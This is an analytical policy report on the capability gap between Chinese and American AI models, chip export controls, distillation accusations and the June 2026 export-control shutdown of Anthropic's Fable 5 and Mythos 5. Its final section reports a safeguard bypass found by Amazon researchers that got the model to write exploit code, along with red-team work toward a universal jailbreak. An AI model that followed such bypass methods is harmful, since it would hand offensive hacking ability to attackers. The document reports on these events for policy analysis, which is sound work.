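CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was about as good on public benchmarks without costing much more per token. CAISI counted the full cost of each task that both models solved, and across seven benchmarks V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Some of that spread comes from how the companies price tokens. DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, but less for output, and only a fifth as much for input that the model has recently read. This favors DeepSeek on tasks that reread the same material many times.

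A gap in months doesn't show whether the cheaper model is good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. A company that needs a model only for those tasks may see no reason to pay more for a better one.

### Other estimates from 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate covers open-weight models from any country, although the strongest are mostly Chinese. For each day, Epoch found the best open-weight model and the last date when the leading model was not significantly better than it. To test significance, Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least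 5% of the samples, Epoch treated it as having caught up.

That rule favors the trailing model because a model that is probably worse can still count as equal. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average gap rose from four months to six.

Epoch AI's index also provides a rough check. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an eight-month lag corresponds to about 9 points and a four-month lag to a little under 5. Epoch measured a gap of 8 points between the best open-weight and closed models, which is almost seven months of progress at that rate and about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI and Epoch therefore disagree less than "eight months" and "four months" suggest, and much of the remaining difference comes from how Epoch treats near ties.

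Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

For hacking alone, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months in July 2026. UK AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in hacking. UK AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many more of them.

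CAISI reached similar results for GLM-5.2. Its July assessment reported that the model's overall ability was like that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability like that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. The two offices used different tasks, so their agreement is fairly good evidence for the four-month estimate.

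UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after its launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give a gap in months, but the results on The Last Ones, a 32-step test attack, allow a rough estimate. K3 reached step 17 on average, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. K3's overall hacking score is based on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so it is much less certain than the other models' scores.

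Estimates since then have not converged. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's estimate of a four-month gap. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave Mozilla's range as three to six months and cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The November article also warned that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies succeed in blocking distillation.

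| Source | Models | Tasks | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| NIST, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four subjects; hacking alone | About 6 months; about 4 months |
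| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | General ability | 6–7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

The gap can disappear depending on which tasks are tested. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena within hours of its launch, the first Chinese model to do so. A week later, K3 failed to take full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The best American models succeeded in about 20.

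The gap between Chinese and US models can differ even between two hacking tests. Zhipu's own results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting vulnerabilities (84.5% to 83.8%) but well behind it on ExploitBench (54.4% to 78.0%). A defender who wants to know how soon attackers will have a particular ability should use the estimate for that ability, not a general index.

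Developers can also train models for public tests, intentionally or not. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found much larger gaps on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on the public software benchmark and by 34 on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI has never published.

GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% on the public benchmark and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. V4 Pro's lower score on PortBench is therefore not proof that DeepSeek trained on the public questions. PortBench may just be hard enough to separate strong models better. Epoch still believes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and gives this as one reason its four-month estimate may be too low.

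Elicitation can raise or lower the estimated gap. CAISI used a special prompt from Zhipu for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. UK AISI made no such effort for open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Both offices also limit the number of tokens per attempt rather than the cost. At list prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with Opus. On a task that V4 Pro solves occasionally, a comparison at equal cost would show a smaller gap.

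Most estimates leave out unreleased models. This omission matters more for the American side if, as Epoch suspects, leading closed developers sometimes withhold their best models. CAISI can test some of these models, and it included Mythos Preview in its GLM-5.2 assessment.

A related problem is that the count normally starts at release, although a company may finish a model well before then. The two gaps are connected by a simple formula:

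gap between finishing dates = gap between release dates + American holding time − Chinese holding time

Release dates can misstate how far Chinese models are behind, because companies hold finished models for different lengths of time before releasing them. If a Chinese model comes out eight months after its American equivalent, but the American company held its model for two months of testing and the Chinese company held its own for two weeks, the gap in development is nine and a half months. Chinese companies do sometimes delay releases. In August, for example, Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Nobody publishes holding times consistently enough to correct the estimates for them.

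The gap also depends on when it is measured, because it is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model appears and then grows as American companies release better ones. CAISI and UK AISI compare release dates, while Epoch averages over every day, including the weeks when the best open-weight model is getting old. Averaging this way should make Epoch's estimate longer than theirs, so it can't explain why Epoch's is shorter.

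### Whether the gap is closing

The same differences make it hard to tell whether China is catching up. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that in May, CAISI's chart showed the gap widening while the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding steady. The Decoder suspected CAISI of having a political agenda. It may have one, but its assessment two months later put the leading Chinese model closer to the frontier, which would be odd if CAISI were trying to exaggerate the American lead.

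The gap is confusing partly because it can widen in points without widening in months. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier sped up by about 90% in April 2024. After a speedup like that, a constant eight-month lag covers nearly twice as many points as before, so the lines on a chart move apart even though Chinese models are no further behind in time.

In hacking, the gap appears to be shrinking. UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for the newer ones. Two measurements are too few to support the forecast of Srinivas Padmanabhuni, technology chief of AiEnsured, who told NDTV that "soon there won't be a gap at all". UK AISI also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

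Zhipu's newest model apparently matched Mythos Preview within about five months. The House Homeland Security Committee relied on a report of this when it declared in November that China was no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Five months isn't much less than six, and the larger change was in what a model that far behind the frontier could do. In 2025, such a model struggled with the harder hacking tests, but by the autumn of 2026 one could build complete attacks, and anyone could download it.

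### What a 30-day review would cost

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded to Kimi K3 by arguing that the United States must not slow AI development with excessive regulation. Whether that argument applies to a pre-release review depends on whether the review delays development or only release. The United States would lose the full length of a 30-day review only if development stopped while officials tested the model. That loss would be about 12% of an eight-month gap or 25% of a four-month gap.

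The June order doesn't require development to stop during the review, so a company can train its next model and its engineers can keep using the finished one. In the formula above, the review adds at most 30 days to the American holding time and shortens the gap between releases by the same amount, so the gap between finishing dates stays the same.

A company that releases a model a month late loses a month of sales and may lose some customers to a cheaper Chinese model. It also gets user feedback a month later, which could slow its next model a little. But even a full 30-day halt in development would set the company back only about 1.2 points on Epoch's index. Epoch's 90% interval for the average gap between open-weight and closed models runs from 7 to 11 points, so the loss would be too small to show up in that estimate.

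Repeated halts could erase much of the lead. Suppose a company finishes a major model every six months and does no work on the next one until the government has spent 30 days reviewing the last. Each cycle would then take seven months. After two years, the company would be nearly three and a half months behind where it would have been without the halts, which is over 40% of an eight-month gap and most of a four-month one. This is the strongest argument that reviews would let China catch up, but it assumes a much stricter system than the one Trump created.

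Delaying the release of American models may also slow Chinese developers. According to the House committee, much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, although Tom's Hardware notes that several Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. If a Chinese company needs an American model's answers to train its own, a 30-day delay could also set it back 30 days, leaving the gap unchanged. A company that needs the answers for only part of the work would lose less time. Nobody has measured this dependence well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

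UK AISI values the gap mainly because it gives time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes available without safeguards. If the gap in hacking ability is four months, getting the model 30 days before release gives the government's own defenders about a quarter more time.

The size of the gap matters much more for proposals to slow development itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that any slowdown will be "limited by the lead that US companies have". A six-month pause would use up a four-month lead but leave two months of an eight-month one. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable. None of them had a clear answer, so a more accurate estimate of the gap would not have settled the question for them.

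## Using test results to judge controls on chips and copying

The United States tries to slow Chinese AI developers by restricting sales of the advanced chips they need to train and run large models, and by pressing American companies to stop Chinese rivals from training on their models' answers (distillation). A test score measures what a Chinese model can do, so a high score alone doesn't prove that either policy failed. It doesn't show which chips the developer used, whose answers the model learned from, or how good the model would have been without the controls.

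A Chinese model's high score is evidence against a control only if that score was more likely with a useless control than with an effective one. Suppose an official thinks chip controls are equally likely to have slowed China or done nothing. She believes a model as strong as Moonshot's Kimi K3 had an 80% chance of appearing by July 2026 if the controls did nothing, and a 60% chance if they worked. When K3 appears, she should raise her probability that the controls did nothing only from 50% to 57%. She could learn more by writing down beforehand how far a working control should set Chinese developers back.

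### Chips sold, held up and rented

The US government introduced controls on advanced AI chips in 2022 and has since loosened and tightened them. It cleared Nvidia's H20 for sale in China in mid-2025 and the much more capable H200 about half a year later, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* (2026). Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, with the government taking 25% of sales. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) put the H200 roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which still could not be sold to China.

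On January 15, 2026, BIS changed how it reviews applications to export advanced chips to China, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It had presumed that it would refuse these licenses, but it now considers each application on its merits if the chip stays below set limits on processing power and memory speed. For each type of chip, the computing power a seller exports to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. The exports can't delay American orders, and the buyer can't be a military user or give one remote access. An independent American laboratory has to check the chips in every shipment, usually by testing a sample.

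Nvidia and AMD asked to sell China 3.4 million chips between December and May. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter of them, according to license records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November (totals from Freedom Bunker's *Revealed*, 2026). BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent, although the Pentagon already listed it as a company linked to China's military. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* adds that BIS approved a combined 122,000 for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD before the Pentagon added them to the list in June.

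Few of these chips reached China at first. In May, Engadget cited a Reuters report that ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but had received none. They had pulled back from buying after guidance from Beijing, which wants them to use Chinese chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones. Deliveries picked up later in the year, and Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them. On November 17, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason.

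Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. BIS had long advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

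BIS closed most of this route on November 19, 2026. A data center anywhere in the world now needs a license to give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure for chips, or about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Most buyers also need a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule also covers a third party that trains a model and supplies it to a Chinese company, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (December 1, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures without naming any, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia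 Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

### Three readings of a strong Chinese model

People who want to sell China more chips can cite a strong Chinese model as proof that the controls failed. On this view, American companies lost a huge market and China built good models anyway. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helped their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, similarly defended the H200 sales by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

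Supporters of the controls can reply that the model would have been better, or would have come sooner, if its developer had been free to buy chips. The request for 3.4 million chips in about half a year is some evidence for this, because it suggests Chinese buyers wanted far more than they had, though Nvidia and AMD may have asked for more than they expected to sell. The request doesn't show how much the extra chips would have improved Chinese models, since a company might use most of them to serve customers.

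A third possibility is that the developer got around the controls by using chips it had bought before the rules tightened, smuggled in or rented abroad. The model's performance would then be weak evidence of whether a well-enforced control works. The right response depends on which method the developer used, because a stockpile loses its value as chips age, smuggling requires better policing, and only renting required a new rule. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says that two companies named in Nvidia's applications are fronts for smuggling. The New York Times found empty offices at both companies' addresses, according to Freedom Bunker, but this doesn't show that smuggled chips trained any particular model.

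Licensed H200 sales can't have contributed to V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, before any of those chips had arrived. They are also unlikely to have contributed much to GLM-5.2 in June or Kimi K3 in July, since training a large model usually takes months. Kessler told Mast's committee in July that there had been very few deliveries, according to the aggregator HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026). Critics therefore can't blame the H200 sales for the Chinese models that CAISI tested that spring and summer, though earlier H20 sales could have contributed to them.

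Renting chips is the best-documented way around the controls. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026), a law firm blog post, describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became leading importers of advanced chips after the controls on China tightened. But Chinese companies didn't necessarily use rented chips to train frontier models. ByteDance, for instance, also needs computing power to choose videos for TikTok users, and BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems from the November rule.

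All three readings can be partly true. A developer might pay more to rent chips in Malaysia than it would at home, and release a strong model a few months later than it otherwise would have. In that case, the controls would have slowed the developer but also had a serious loophole.

### What an outside tester can observe

To distinguish between these interpretations, an investigator would want to know how much computing power the developer used for training, which chips it used, and how much the finished model costs to run. A tester who downloads the model can learn only part of this.

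| Information | What it would help to settle | What the downloaded model reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Whether the developer needed many advanced chips | The model's size, but not how much text it was trained on |
| Type and source of chips | Whether the developer used Chinese, stockpiled, smuggled or rented chips | Almost nothing reliable |
| Cost of serving the model | Whether a shortage of chips limits how many people can use it | Its speed on the tester's chips, but not the developer's cost |

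A standard rule of thumb gives the training compute *C*, in arithmetic operations, as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. Anyone with the weights can work out *N*, but *D* has to come from the developer. Suppose a model uses 40 billion parameters per token and trained on 15 trillion tokens. It needed about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, which is a reasonable assumption for a large training run, 10,000 H200s could finish the job in about ten days. The 750 chips that a Chinese company may still rent without a license would take about four and a half months.

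A strong model of this size would therefore be weak evidence of smuggling, since its developer could have trained it on fairly few chips. A model that needed ten times as much computing power would take 750 chips almost four years, so its developer must have had a larger supply. But the estimate covers only one successful training run, not failed experiments or the later training that teaches a model to reason or use tools, neither of which leaves a clear record in the weights.

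The weights also don't identify the chips used to train a model. They are numbers, and a developer can train a model on Nvidia chips and then publish a version that runs on Huawei's. The developer may name its chips in a technical report, but it has good reason to omit any it got illegally. The useful evidence is in sales records, customs data and data center accounts.

BIS can get these records much more easily than a model tester can. License applicants must list the Chinese companies that would use the chips remotely, and under the November rule BIS expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS and CAISI are both part of the Commerce Department, so officials could compare a Chinese model's capabilities with the chips its developer is known to have had.

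A tester can measure the cost of serving a model more directly by running it and counting how many tokens a given chip produces per second, but this doesn't show what the developer pays. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers run heavy losses and receive state investment and subsidized computing power. A low price may therefore mean that the model is efficient, that the developer has plenty of chips, or that someone else is paying. CAISI's cost comparisons use prices, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

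### The accusations of distillation

A developer distilling a stronger model may collect its written reasoning as well as its answers, or have it grade the weaker model's attempts. Distillation is common. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its own larger ones, and that academics often distill commercial models for research. American companies have also distilled each other's models. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026). Chinese companies are accused of distilling American models on a huge scale, in secret and against the developers' terms of use.

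OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation. In February 2026 it told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to distill models, according to Mahmood's testimony to the same committee (2026). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Fox News. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts might not have stood out on their own.

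The White House took up the accusation on April 23 in a memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director. The memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from U.S. AI companies through millions of requests since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies said the Chinese government likely knew. To get around American companies' ban on Chinese users, the developers allegedly bought access through "transfer stations",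 gray-market services that forward requests and hide their origin. They also spread requests over pools of paid subscriptions and switched routes when one was blocked.

Three agencies with access to secret intelligence may well have strong evidence, but they published little of it. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, they list the American models involved and the skills copied but show no account records. The DeepSeek list also includes GPT-5 among the models distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant a later version of V3 and got the dates wrong, but an error this easy to spot is a reason not to take the other details on trust.

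The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. "Billions" of tokens could plausibly mean ten billion, which is less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion in the example above, so distillation on this scale could not replace ordinary training. It could still matter a great deal near the end of training, when developers teach a model to reason or write software using a much smaller set of carefully chosen examples. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 in July, so Moonshot probably used that data only in the last stage of training.

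The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek probably didn't pay much for that data. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, less than 3% of DeepSeek's figure. The agencies have a better point if they mean the cost of the American research behind the data, which DeepSeek didn't have to pay.

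Distillation also makes it harder to judge the chip controls. According to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, the agencies say distillation reduces the need for large amounts of computing power. If so, a strong Chinese model could mean the chip controls worked well enough to push its developer into copying.

The House committees reached a similar finding in November 2026. They received classified briefings and consulted American developers, but they also drew on the September advisory, so their finding is not independent confirmation. They added that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Several Chinese developers deny relying on distillation, but the six accused companies do not seem to have answered the advisory in detail.

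### How to prove copying

Similar answers are poor evidence that one model learned from another. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. If each gets 90% of multiple-choice questions right and they make their mistakes independently, they will still give the same answer to about 81% of the questions. Two models may also share a writing style because both trained on the same websites. A Chinese model that calls itself ChatGPT may have learned to do so from ChatGPT conversations people have posted online.

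Shared mistakes are more revealing. In this example, both models would get the same ten or so questions wrong, and with three wrong options per question, they would pick the same wrong option about three times by chance. The odds of nine or more matches by chance would be about 1 in 2,800. But some wrong options are popular with all models, and the two models may have been trained on the same faulty textbook. An investigator would need to compare the pair with other models that had no opportunity to copy.

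American developers' logs are better evidence that someone collected answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that include accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit at once, and groups of accounts that change their identifying details together. Each could have an innocent explanation, such as a busy customer-service program. Payment records or internet addresses may connect the accounts to a Chinese company, although transfer stations exist partly to prevent this. A clear connection would show that the company collected the answers, but not how much they improved its model.

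A developer could connect the logs to a finished model by planting harmless quirks in its answers. The agencies already advise companies to vary their responses to suspected accounts, for example by taking a different route to a correct answer, so that the data is less useful for training. Companies could use the same method to mark their answers. Suppose Anthropic put five quirks into the answers it gave one group of accounts and nobody else. If each had an independent 1% chance of turning up in an unrelated model, the chance of all five appearing would be one in ten billion. But Chinese developers may filter the quirks out, and the agencies say that some already check their data for such countermeasures. A Chinese developer could also have received the answers from a data supplier that didn't disclose where they came from.

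CAISI could help with this kind of check because it has agreements with the main American developers and can run Chinese open-weight models on its own machines. An American developer could give it a list of secret marks to look for without revealing them to competitors. The strongest evidence would come from inside the Chinese company, such as training files, internal messages or an employee's testimony. Only that company could show how much distillation helped, by training the same model with and without the copied answers.

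### Has BIS used CAISI's results?

BIS does not appear to have cited a CAISI evaluation in any chip rule or license decision. The January rule doesn't mention CAISI and requires testing only of the chips. The Commerce Department says it bases its H200 licensing on that rule (Goel, 2026, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*). *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives a legal loophole as the reason for the remote-access rule, rather than the strength of any Chinese model, and says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. License files are normally confidential, so officials could have used CAISI's results without saying so.

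The policy also changed in ways that the test results don't explain. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones, and about ten weeks later Trump agreed to sell China better chips. An official could have used the same report to argue that the controls were working and should stay, or that China was too far behind for the sales to matter. Congress has used the tests more openly. When the House Homeland Security Committee called for tougher measures against Chinese models, it cited NIST's finding that a Zhipu model was the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking.

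The remote-access rule gives CAISI a chance to produce more useful evidence. If rented chips have been important, Chinese models that begin training after mid-February 2027 should improve more slowly. American companies are also trying to block distillation, so a slowdown alone would not prove that the rule had worked. If the rule did work, Chinese developers that rented many chips abroad should slow down more than those that trained at home. BIS could use data center records to identify which companies rented chips, and CAISI could give their models the same tests before and after.

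## Restricting release and foreign access after a test

A government that wants to keep rivals from using a model on an American company's servers has to control who can access it, because customs officers can't stop it at a border as they can a chip. The Commerce Department first tried this in June 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### The sequence of events in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned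 release, and that officials had not objected.

On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government referred publicly only to a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon.

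Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national-security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that a named export now needs a license.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which immediately required Anthropic to have a license to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top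 AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, and users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 listed US institutions and for the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). The department had assessed "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up with the wrong users, and Lutnick found the safeguards adequate (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Fable 5 stayed blocked, although it had the stronger safeguards. This suggests that officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since they knew every institution on the list but could not know every member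 of the public.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models". The last commitment gives the government a say in releases unrelated to Amazon's report.

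### What testing contributed

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities instead of a single task. Four days before the order to suspend access, however, the head of UK AISI's red team claimed "substantial progress" towards one, according to a SiliconANGLE report repeated in News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026).

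CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before the shutdown, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But officials let the launch go ahead on June 9 and reversed themselves by June 12. The main known change in between was Amazon's report, so a CAISI result probably didn't trigger the order. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, three days after the models went offline.

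Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a different account in July. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged to CAISI. Both accounts could be true. CAISI may have measured how well the model could hack, and Amazon's report may then have persuaded officials that the safeguards would not keep users from that ability. But a test of hacking ability can't show whether Amazon's technique worked, and officials had less than a day to check that before they sent the letter.

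Kessler also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place, and said the law didn't require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS doesn't necessarily consult them on is-informed letters. Skipping that review could save important time in an emergency. But it also meant that nobody outside the Commerce Department had to agree that the evidence was good enough, although the Defense and Energy departments both employ people who test models for hacking or weapons risks.

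CAISI had a clearer role in ending the controls. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to catch Amazon's technique. According to the Miami Herald, CAISI tested the classifier and approved the new safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they "are extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate.

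### The dispute over Amazon's report

The government's case starts from the fact that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep that ability from the public, so a way around them matters more than it would in a weaker model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's argument that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused.

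Amazon was also a credible source because it stood to lose money from a shutdown, as a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official complained that the company's response had damaged the government's trust. Another source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or started on a fix. Officials could reasonably have feared a delay more than a false alarm, because a hospital might recover less easily from an attack the model made possible than customers would from losing the model for a weekend.

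Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. The company gave the same problems to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could do this too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

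Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a strong interest in this result. In its first statement, it mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, already known flaws, not the exploit code it described on June 30. Even so, the Kimi K2.7 result damages the case for an order based on military-intelligence use, because a Chinese intelligence unit could already get this particular help from a Chinese model.

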